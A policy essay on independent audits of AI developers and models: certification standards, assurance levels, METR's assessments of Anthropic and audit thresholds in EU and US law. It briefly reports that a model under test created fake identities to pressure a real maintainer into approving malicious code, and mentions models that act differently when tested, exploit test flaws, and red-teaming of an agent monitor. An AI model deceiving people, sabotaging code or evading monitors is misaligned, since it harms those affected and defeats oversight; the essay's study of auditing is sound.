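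The draft also bars certifiers from advising the companies they certify on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out those companies' internal audits, even under another name. Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow such rules. India's accreditation board, NABCB, does this with its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which includes the published standard's ban on recommending specific solutions to clients.

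This ban conflicts with part of the proposal by Mökander and colleagues, who want auditors to work with developers to reduce risks and shape the design of future models. That could make the models safer, but an auditor who helped design a safeguard would later have to judge their own work. The ISO rule is better for assurance, and a developer can still hire a separate adviser. The draft also allows certifiers to point out weaknesses, as long as they leave the remedy to the client.

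*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for auditing whether management processes exist. If a developer's process is to test every model before release and have a manager approve the results, a certifier can confirm this from the records. But if the company allows a model to fail up to 10% of its safety tests, a model that fails 9% could pass and still be dangerous.

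The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 supports this reading. It requires certifiers to have insurance, but a note explains that the liability concerns breaches of organisational obligations and is not product liability. Certifying an AI product is a separate process under another standard, where the management certificate can serve as one piece of evidence. Taking a developer's certificate as proof that its model is safe is the reverse of an abstraction error, because it treats a finding about the company as a finding about one of its products.

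A customer can still learn from the certificate that the developer has a process for handling risks. The audit meets all three preconditions because a management system is a definable subject, the standard supplies the criteria, and the company's records supply the evidence. Bodkin and colleagues also mention recent high-profile incidents involving the companies' unreleased models. These do not show that the certifiers were wrong, because certifying a management system does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

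### Gaps between the layers

Auditors can assess every layer correctly and still miss a fault in how the layers interact. Suppose the developer of the design model releases a new version that is more accurate on average but makes thin parts slightly too thin. The model auditor reports an improvement. The company auditor confirms that the developer followed its update procedure, which doesn't require it to warn customers. The dental laboratory's auditor approved the implants when the laboratory was using the old version. Implants then start to crack, even though all three reports are accurate.

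Manheim and colleagues note that responsibility is unclear when harm comes from the way a system, its deployment and its use interact. Ema and colleagues say that AI audits are difficult partly because development and operation are spread across several organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because this would make liability clear, with a developer liable if and only if its model's safety guarantees failed. They think the real allocation of responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy" and that nobody yet understands it well.

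Auditors could make such faults easier to catch by stating what each conclusion depends on. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The laboratory's report would then name the model version and expire when the developer replaced it. The laboratory would need to know about the replacement, so its auditor should also check that the contract requires the developer to give notice.

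Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits for the companies that build applications, but thought they would be difficult because so many organisations do this work. This concern is reasonable for a dental laboratory with ten employees, but less convincing for a large bank or car maker, which already has staff who manage risk and keep records.

Audits could also miss models that a company uses only internally. Mökander and colleagues tie model audits to a model's release and application audits to the products built on it, so an internal model might never undergo either. Bodkin and colleagues report that developers used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before deploying them publicly. They point out that rules that apply only from public deployment do not address the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

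Those risks are growing because AI now does much of the work of AI development. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development, meaning Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A hidden flaw in the internal model could introduce errors into the next model's code or training data before any pre-release audit began.

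Company audits are the best way to cover models that a developer uses internally. Mökander and colleagues expect governance auditors to examine the safeguards on high-risk projects that a developer would rather not discuss publicly, and Brundage and colleagues explicitly include internal deployment. Bodkin and colleagues would also test whether staff understand the work that AI does for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the developer's trading strategies, staff and other models, so testing the trading model alone would not be enough. An audit standard could cover much of this internal use by counting it as deployment, so that a model would need an audit before staff gave it access to money, code or training runs.

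## What can today's audits of general-purpose models conclude?

Auditing a developer's internal use of AI requires access inside the company, and developers differ in how much access they give outsiders. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers distinguish a brief test of one product from years of inspection. At higher levels, the auditor examines more and relies less on the company's claims.

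### Four levels of assurance

An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor has black-box access, so they can send the model requests and read its replies but cannot see its inner workings. They can also try several versions, read the model's written reasoning, and switch off the classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers). The company provides an organisation chart, a few internal documents and some interviews. The auditor can run private tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to get around the safeguards. This is enough to find abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take more skill to draw out, undisclosed training runs, or anything the company deliberately hides.

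In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a three-week test at this level, the auditors found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Very little follows from this. A system that succeeded in one attack in ten would not be reliable, but a criminal who let it try 30 times would have a 96% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The conclusion also covers only new attacks, while old ones still work against computers that nobody has updated. A gang with six months might find better ways to prompt the model than the auditors found in three weeks. The company's engineers might also be using a more capable model that the auditors never saw.

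Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. They still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI because it is better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and also covers the company's practices. The auditor gets grey-box access, which adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. The auditor can also remove safeguards, read samples of usage logs, check how the company divides its computing power, and study past incidents. They interview staff in several departments to check whether people follow the official policy, repeat some of the company's evaluations, and check that the model under test is the one customers use.

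An auditor at this level could conclude that the company's tests give the results it reported and that it followed its release procedure for a particular product. The auditor could catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not problems outside the sample. Suppose a developer reports 60 evaluations, five of them wrongly, and the auditor repeats six chosen at random. The auditor would miss all five errors 58% of the time. The auditor also has to assume that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them.

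An AAL-3 audit lasts for years. The auditor has full access to the inside of every model, known as white-box access, and can examine any process or decision. Automated monitoring tracks the models' behaviour and the company's use of computing power, so the auditor could report that no undisclosed training run has exceeded an agreed size. An audit at this level should expose most concealment, but it could fail if someone compromised the monitoring.

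At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, rely on logs that nobody can alter undetected, and destroy some hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for purposes such as checking a US-China agreement, where neither side would accept the other's word. Even these auditors could miss a new method of evasion or chips compromised before delivery.

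In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They were unsure about the top two levels, and suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 at best. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They saw AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

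### Rules for outside evaluators

The EU's main rules on outside testing are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those with systemic risk. Signatories test these models themselves and must also have qualified independent evaluators test them.

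The Code lets a developer skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable.

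The exception for developers that search for a suitable evaluator and find none is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, because the shortage could otherwise block the release of a safe model. But the developer sets the terms of its own search, and might attract nobody suitable if it offers little time or access. The developer also decides how much the extra uncertainty matters, so the lack of an evaluator need not delay the release.

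The Code leaves open how much access evaluators need. The AI Act mentions access through an API (the interface that other software uses to reach a model) and further technical means, including source code. Draft EU rules for the European Commission's own evaluations were more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supported the change, the draft added the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's employees have.

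Evaluators have also set conditions for their own work. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary standard with a checklist that evaluators can use to show they met minimum levels of independence, access and transparency. One condition is that an evaluator's pay should not depend on the results. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

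AEF-1 sets rules for evaluators, not for AI systems. It helps readers judge whether an evaluator was free to report unfavorable findings. But an evaluator could meet every condition and still run a weak test, and the standard does not define what result is good enough.

### Ten days with a model

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated several of Anthropic's models before their release in autumn 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of API access, when it could read the model's reasoning. One test was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

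METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and ten business days of access. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with its own policies, or to assess whether the model was aligned (whether its goals matched its developer's intentions). Readers who know only that METR evaluated the model before release could easily assume it had done both.

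METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR published these observations on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. An AAL-2 auditor would have checked that the snapshot matched the released version.

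These three evaluations come close to AAL-1 in length and access. METR did them under an unpaid agreement, which removes one reason to please the developer. However, METR drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text for Anthropic's release documents. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Readers can't tell which kind of edit Anthropic made, if any.

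After a pilot assessment of four AI companies, METR (2026) wrote that repeating a company-wide assessment at intervals looked like a much more promising approach to misalignment than testing each model at its public release. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), aimed to assess the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and METR found that the agents were doing significant engineering work. METR's view supports the case for company audits, although it has an interest in a service that it is well placed to provide.

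### Checking a developer's argument

An outside reviewer can also check the reasoning in a developer's published case for safety. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey on how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the survey too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative response. In its argument, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

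METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers need to know both METR's conclusion and its doubts about Anthropic's case, because a developer that reaches the right answer by poor reasoning may get the next one wrong. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes.

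An exercise at OpenAI had more practical results. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a summary of the work. The testers found vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Without a follow-up test, the public has to rely on OpenAI's word, and such a test would take little effort compared with the original exercise.

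### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out its deepest assessment so far inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data.

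METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It comes largely from Anthropic's index of combined benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

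METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have worked about 1.2 times as fast as before. No experiment can show how fast the company would have worked without it, so this part of the conclusion depends heavily on METR's judgement.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. This is an example of the expectations gap, which auditors can reduce by putting the range in the headline finding.

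Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR could also disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, which lets readers discount the conclusions accordingly.

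Anthropic also restricted what METR could examine. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The fair conclusion here is that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the split. That falls short of an accusation, but customers and governments should know it.

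By December 2026, AAL-1 was a working practice, at least between METR and Anthropic. The eleven-week assessment reached AAL-2 in its length, interviews and internal data, but only partly in its scope. METR was estimating the pace of research, so it was not trying to check the company's safety practices as a whole, and it lost the compute check that AAL-2 would include. Nothing in these assessments comes near the continuous monitoring and unrestricted authority of AAL-3. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", which could become a step towards AAL-3 if it lasts. The estimate of early 2027 for AAL-3 looks optimistic.

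Coverage is uneven too. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in pilot risk assessments. All five are American or belong to American companies, and all took part voluntarily.

### What deeper access adds

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send requests and read replies will miss too much. With a model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material such as the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

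Suppose a chatbot refuses all 300 of an auditor's requests for help with making a dangerous virus. With only black-box access to the finished product, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses to share it. The difference would matter if a thief stole the weights and trained the refusals away. An auditor given a version without safeguards could measure the ability directly.

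In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI similarly separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards hold, and wants evaluators to state which they are running. It also wants them to report how they checked that the result is valid, including whether the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

Deeper access can also show that a worrying test result is a false alarm. If a model does alarmingly well on a set of questions about pathogens, it may have the ability the questions are meant to test, or the questions and answers may have been in its training data. An auditor with access to that data can find out. But even white-box access has limits, because nobody can yet predict everything a large model will do from its weights, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

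An auditor with access to a company's records can check the company's own statements against them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

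The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so an outsider who saw only that statement would have had no reason to question it. The private report showed METR how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

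### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic argues that malicious actors could use some of it, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Weights are the most valuable of these secrets, and each additional person with access to them increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls can limit what a company may share, and that an auditor who works for several developers might carry information between them.

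Testing can also cause trouble outside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. This is a reason to test powerful agents in closed environments with simulated maintainers, rather than to test them less.

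The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, treats outside assessments as a supplement to the company's own work. Developers first assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. At either stage, a third party can confirm claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate". This flexibility saves effort on minor claims, but it lets the company with the most to lose from a bad result decide when to involve a third party.

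Many objections to sharing information apply more to publication than to the auditor's access. Companies already let outsiders examine sensitive records during mergers, using isolated rooms and staff who take no part in competing decisions. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on devices it monitors. Software can also let an auditor test a model without copying it. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of such software with Anthropic and the UK institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use. The full report could go to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version.

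In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks this would let rival developers copy good safety practices, let independent scientists join the debate, and show which evaluators are competent. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

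These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Details of how a company monitors its agents would help rivals to be safer, so keeping them secret is hard to defend unless they would also help someone evade the monitoring. Estimates of algorithmic progress could help rivals move faster, so Anthropic's reason for redacting them is plausible. Outsiders can't check that each redaction was made for that reason, but an independent referee could if shown the full text in confidence.

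Developers' control over access also puts pressure on evaluators. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it; a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed both problems, but a standard shouldn't depend on every evaluator doing the same. A legal right to access would remove the fear of losing it, and a compulsory gap between auditing a company and working for it would reduce conflicts of interest over jobs.

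### The weakest precondition

Most of these assessments had a subject that an auditor could define, either a particular snapshot of a model or a company during a stated period. Evaluators could obtain some of the evidence they needed, and it improved greatly as they moved from API access to company records. Criteria were the weakest of the three preconditions. METR's question of whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's research was important, but two competent auditors could agree on every measurement and still answer it differently.

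Cotra goes further and argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She thinks developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first, as scientists do, and then develop standards from it. Governments are also working on methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published best practice for third-party evaluators.

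Cotra is right about broad claims. No auditor today could give even limited assurance that a company adequately manages the risk of losing control of its AI, because suitable criteria are missing. But auditors can already check narrower claims. With AAL-2 access, they can establish whether a developer ran the evaluations it reported, followed its own release procedure, and stopped a deployment when its policy required it to. These checks would reveal whether a company had ignored its procedure, but not whether the procedure was good enough.

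Developers could make more of their claims auditable by deciding beforehand how to treat uncertainty. METR's estimate for Anthropic had a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3, so it could not show whether research had passed a limit of two. If a developer had instead promised to add safeguards as soon as the top of an independent evaluator's range reached two, the same estimate would have been enough to show that safeguards were required.

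## Which systems should have to be audited?

Nearly every audit of a general-purpose model so far has been voluntary. A law that made audits compulsory would need a trigger, or test, to decide which systems or companies it covers. The main candidates are how general a model is, how much computation went into its training, what it can do, what people use it for, and how large its developer is.

LawAI, a think tank that commented on a draft report about frontier models in California, recommends definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, and are clear and flexible. These aims conflict. Revenue and computation are clear criteria but only loosely related to danger. Dangerous abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but finding them takes expert testing.

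### Thresholds in current laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. All three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Levi and colleagues, New York also requires computing costs above $100 million.

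California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they don't require anyone independent to check what developers publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers. The annual audits start in 2028.

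| Law or bill | Training compute | Developer's size | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | No minimum | Independent evaluators, for developers that sign the Code of Practice |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | None |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | Annual audit from 2028 |
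| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest developers |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. Developers may not make an auditor's pay depend on the results. The framework the auditor checks must also cover risks from models the developer uses internally.

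Each developer writes its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with lax standards could therefore get a clean report.

The penalties are also small. A first violation, such as skipping the audit, costs at most $1 million, or no more than 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million. The limit rises to $3 million for later violations, so a developer could not count on skipping audits cheaply every year.

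### Revenue, spending and users

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but it misses any company that trains a powerful model before it has much to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes this criticism of the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. Under the draft's revenue thresholds, a lab with plenty of capital and no sales could train frontier models without any obligations under the act.

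Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act tried to fix this by adding a spending test. Under the July version, described in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue.

The audit requirement begins one tier up, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. A lab that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would therefore not have to be audited. The July bill closed this gap for disclosure but not for audits. Letting high spending alone trigger an audit would close the gap for audits too.

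The top tier, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would contain about five companies. Each would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessing this is more useful than checking whether a company followed its own framework, but verifiers have no agreed way to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of 10,000 deaths.

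The number of users is another measure of size. In a 2025 draft statute, Ball set a threshold at an average of 25 million American users a month. A user threshold suits harms that grow with a product's audience, such as addiction to a chatbot. It is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which could take only one user, or to risks from a model the company never releases.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other major proposals now in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use.

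Neither that comparison nor *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, gives a compute or revenue threshold for these two bills. For models that a developer keeps to itself, SAFE AI's coverage of internal use matters more than the exact threshold. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue. The July version of FRONTIER would have blocked states from imposing such audits.

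### Why training compute is a weaker guide than it was

Computation is still an attractive trigger for audits because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an auditor can check it against records. LawAI calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and recommends adding capability evaluations. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, because the original measure covers only computation used in pre-training, and developers increasingly improve their models in ways it does not capture.

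One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The Illinois law deals with part of this problem by counting the computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total. But computation used to practise attacks may improve a model's hacking much more than the same amount used to read web pages, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in what they can do.

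Developers and users can also use more computation when they run a model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a hard set on a single attempt. If it makes five independent attempts at each problem and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, it will solve about 83% of them. The extra attempts don't add to the computation used in training, so the model could be well below the legal threshold and still perform far better than its developer's original tests suggested.

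Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, creates a bigger gap. By the usual estimate, training a model with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the American threshold. The small model might still gain much of the larger one's skill in a particular field. Illinois counts the computation used to change an existing model, but a distilled model is usually a separate network, so the computation used to train the larger model probably would not count.

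Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. The leading developers would probably still be covered, because they tend to use such gains to train better models, but companies that reproduce last year's abilities with less computation would not be.

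A threshold therefore needs regular updates, and the American bills make some updates hard. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition under that bill, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The July summary of FRONTIER describes a federal official's power to raise the thresholds but mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would spare ordinary models as computation gets cheaper, but they would have to be lowered to catch dangerous models that need less computation.

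### Counting back a year from the best

Brundage and colleagues apply their one-year limit for frontier AI to scores on a broad set of general benchmarks instead of to training computation. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar 12-month test but applies it only to models. Measuring performance directly would cover a distilled model that matched its teacher, however little computation it took to train.

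Oddly, this kind of trigger can stop applying to a model whose parameters haven't changed. Suppose a model comes out in January 2027 and scores 60 on the benchmarks, higher than any other. A rival scores 64 in April 2027. After April 2028, the first model is more than a year behind and no longer counts as frontier AI. Yet it may have more users than ever, and if it could help someone break into a power company's network in 2027, it still can.

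A model should remain subject to audit until an auditor finds that its abilities are below a fixed level of danger or the developer withdraws it. The reasons to exempt older models are that auditors have limited time, people understand the newest systems least, and defenders may already have fixed the weaknesses that an older model could exploit. But many organisations are slow to install software patches, and patches do nothing about some dangers, such as advice on growing a pathogen.

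The one-year rule also depends on how fast the field is moving. If the best score rose from 50 to 90 in a year, every system scoring at least 50 would be in scope. If it rose only from 90 to 91, a system scoring 89 would be out, even though it was nearly as capable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and think any threshold should be open to change. They also accept that thresholds based on computation or revenue are more predictable for companies. A developer knows its own revenue, but it can't know when a rival's better model will push its own out of scope.

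### Specialised biological models

All these triggers work badly for AI models that specialise in biology. Scientists train these models on data such as DNA or protein sequences and use them to predict structures or design new molecules. Someone could use the same abilities to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards. These figures describe potential misuse, and a digital design is still a long way from a working weapon. But they suggest that a sizeable minority of the best tools deserve a closer look, and that hardly any developers have taken precautions.

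Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual estimate, training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of the American one.

More computation would probably not bring such a model under the Illinois law, which covers only models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law lists expert-level help with biological weapons among its catastrophic risks, but its definitions exclude some of the tools that might provide it. Many of these tools also come from universities and nonprofits, which are unlikely to meet a revenue threshold designed for large AI companies.

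The one-year rule would also miss them. A protein model would score close to zero on general benchmarks, however good it was at designing proteins, because it can't answer questions about subjects like contract law. Brundage and colleagues exclude such models from their definition of frontier AI but say they may still need audits. They suggest several thresholds, some specific to particular risks, and meeting any one would be enough to trigger an audit.

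President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI briefly gave the United States a threshold of this kind. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2 would have been well above the threshold, but so would a model trained with as much computation on crop genomes alone. Regulators could better judge danger by checking whether a model was trained on viruses that infect people and how well it predicts the effects of changing them.

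Some people worry more about general models because they could help a novice who wouldn't know how to use a specialised tool. An auditor can cover part of the danger from biological tools by testing whether a general-purpose agent can operate them, but that wouldn't cover the danger from experts who can use the tools without help. Anyone can copy an open-source model once it is released, so an audit has to come before release to do much good, and an annual audit of the developer could come months too late.

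### Generality and audit duties

Putting the lightest audit duties on narrow models and the heaviest on general ones would be a mistake. A model that only designs proteins may be more dangerous than a chatbot with many uses. Narrow hiring tools and credit scores can also seriously harm people who never chose to use them.

Generality is a poor way to decide whether a system needs an audit, though it still affects how an auditor works, since a general model has many more uses to sample. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Burden and others that would classify models as general-purpose by testing four groups of abilities, including quantitative reasoning and language comprehension. Such tests could settle borderline classifications, but doing well on all four would not necessarily make a model dangerous, and a biological model could be dangerous even if it did poorly on them all.

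A better rule would require an audit in either of two cases. If a system is used in decisions that matter to people's lives, such as those on the EU's high-risk list, the auditor would examine the application. If a model has dangerous abilities, whether it is general or specialised, the auditor would examine the model and its developer. A chatbot that a company uses to reject job applicants might need both kinds of audit, while a tool that recommends songs would normally need neither.

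On either ground, someone other than the company needs to check whether it is covered. Employers in New York City decide for themselves whether the hiring law applies to them, and few have published audits. A developer that tested its own model for dangerous abilities would have a similar incentive to find none.

### The cost of drawing the line wrongly

Any trigger will cover some systems that don't need an audit and miss some that do. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous enough to need an audit, and each audit costs $500,000. A narrow trigger covers ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones, for $10 million. A broad trigger covers 18 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones, for $99 million. The broad trigger catches eight more dangerous models for an extra $89 million, or about $11 million each.

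That may be good value. Illinois treats $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as catastrophic, and the broad trigger would pay for itself if each of those eight audits reduced the chance of a disaster that size by a little over one percentage point. Broad coverage is much harder to justify when the worst outcome is small or easy to reverse.

Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. If a law suddenly required 198 audits, some auditors might rush them, and the dangerous models would get less attention. Small companies that couldn't afford an audit might abandon useful products.

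A short screening test would reduce both kinds of error. In the same example, suppose independent testers screen all 198 models for $20,000 each. They clear 162 of the 180 harmless models but miss one of the 18 dangerous ones. Auditors then examine the remaining 35 in full. The total cost is about $21 million instead of $99 million, and the full audits cover 17 of the 20 dangerous models, compared with ten under the narrow trigger.

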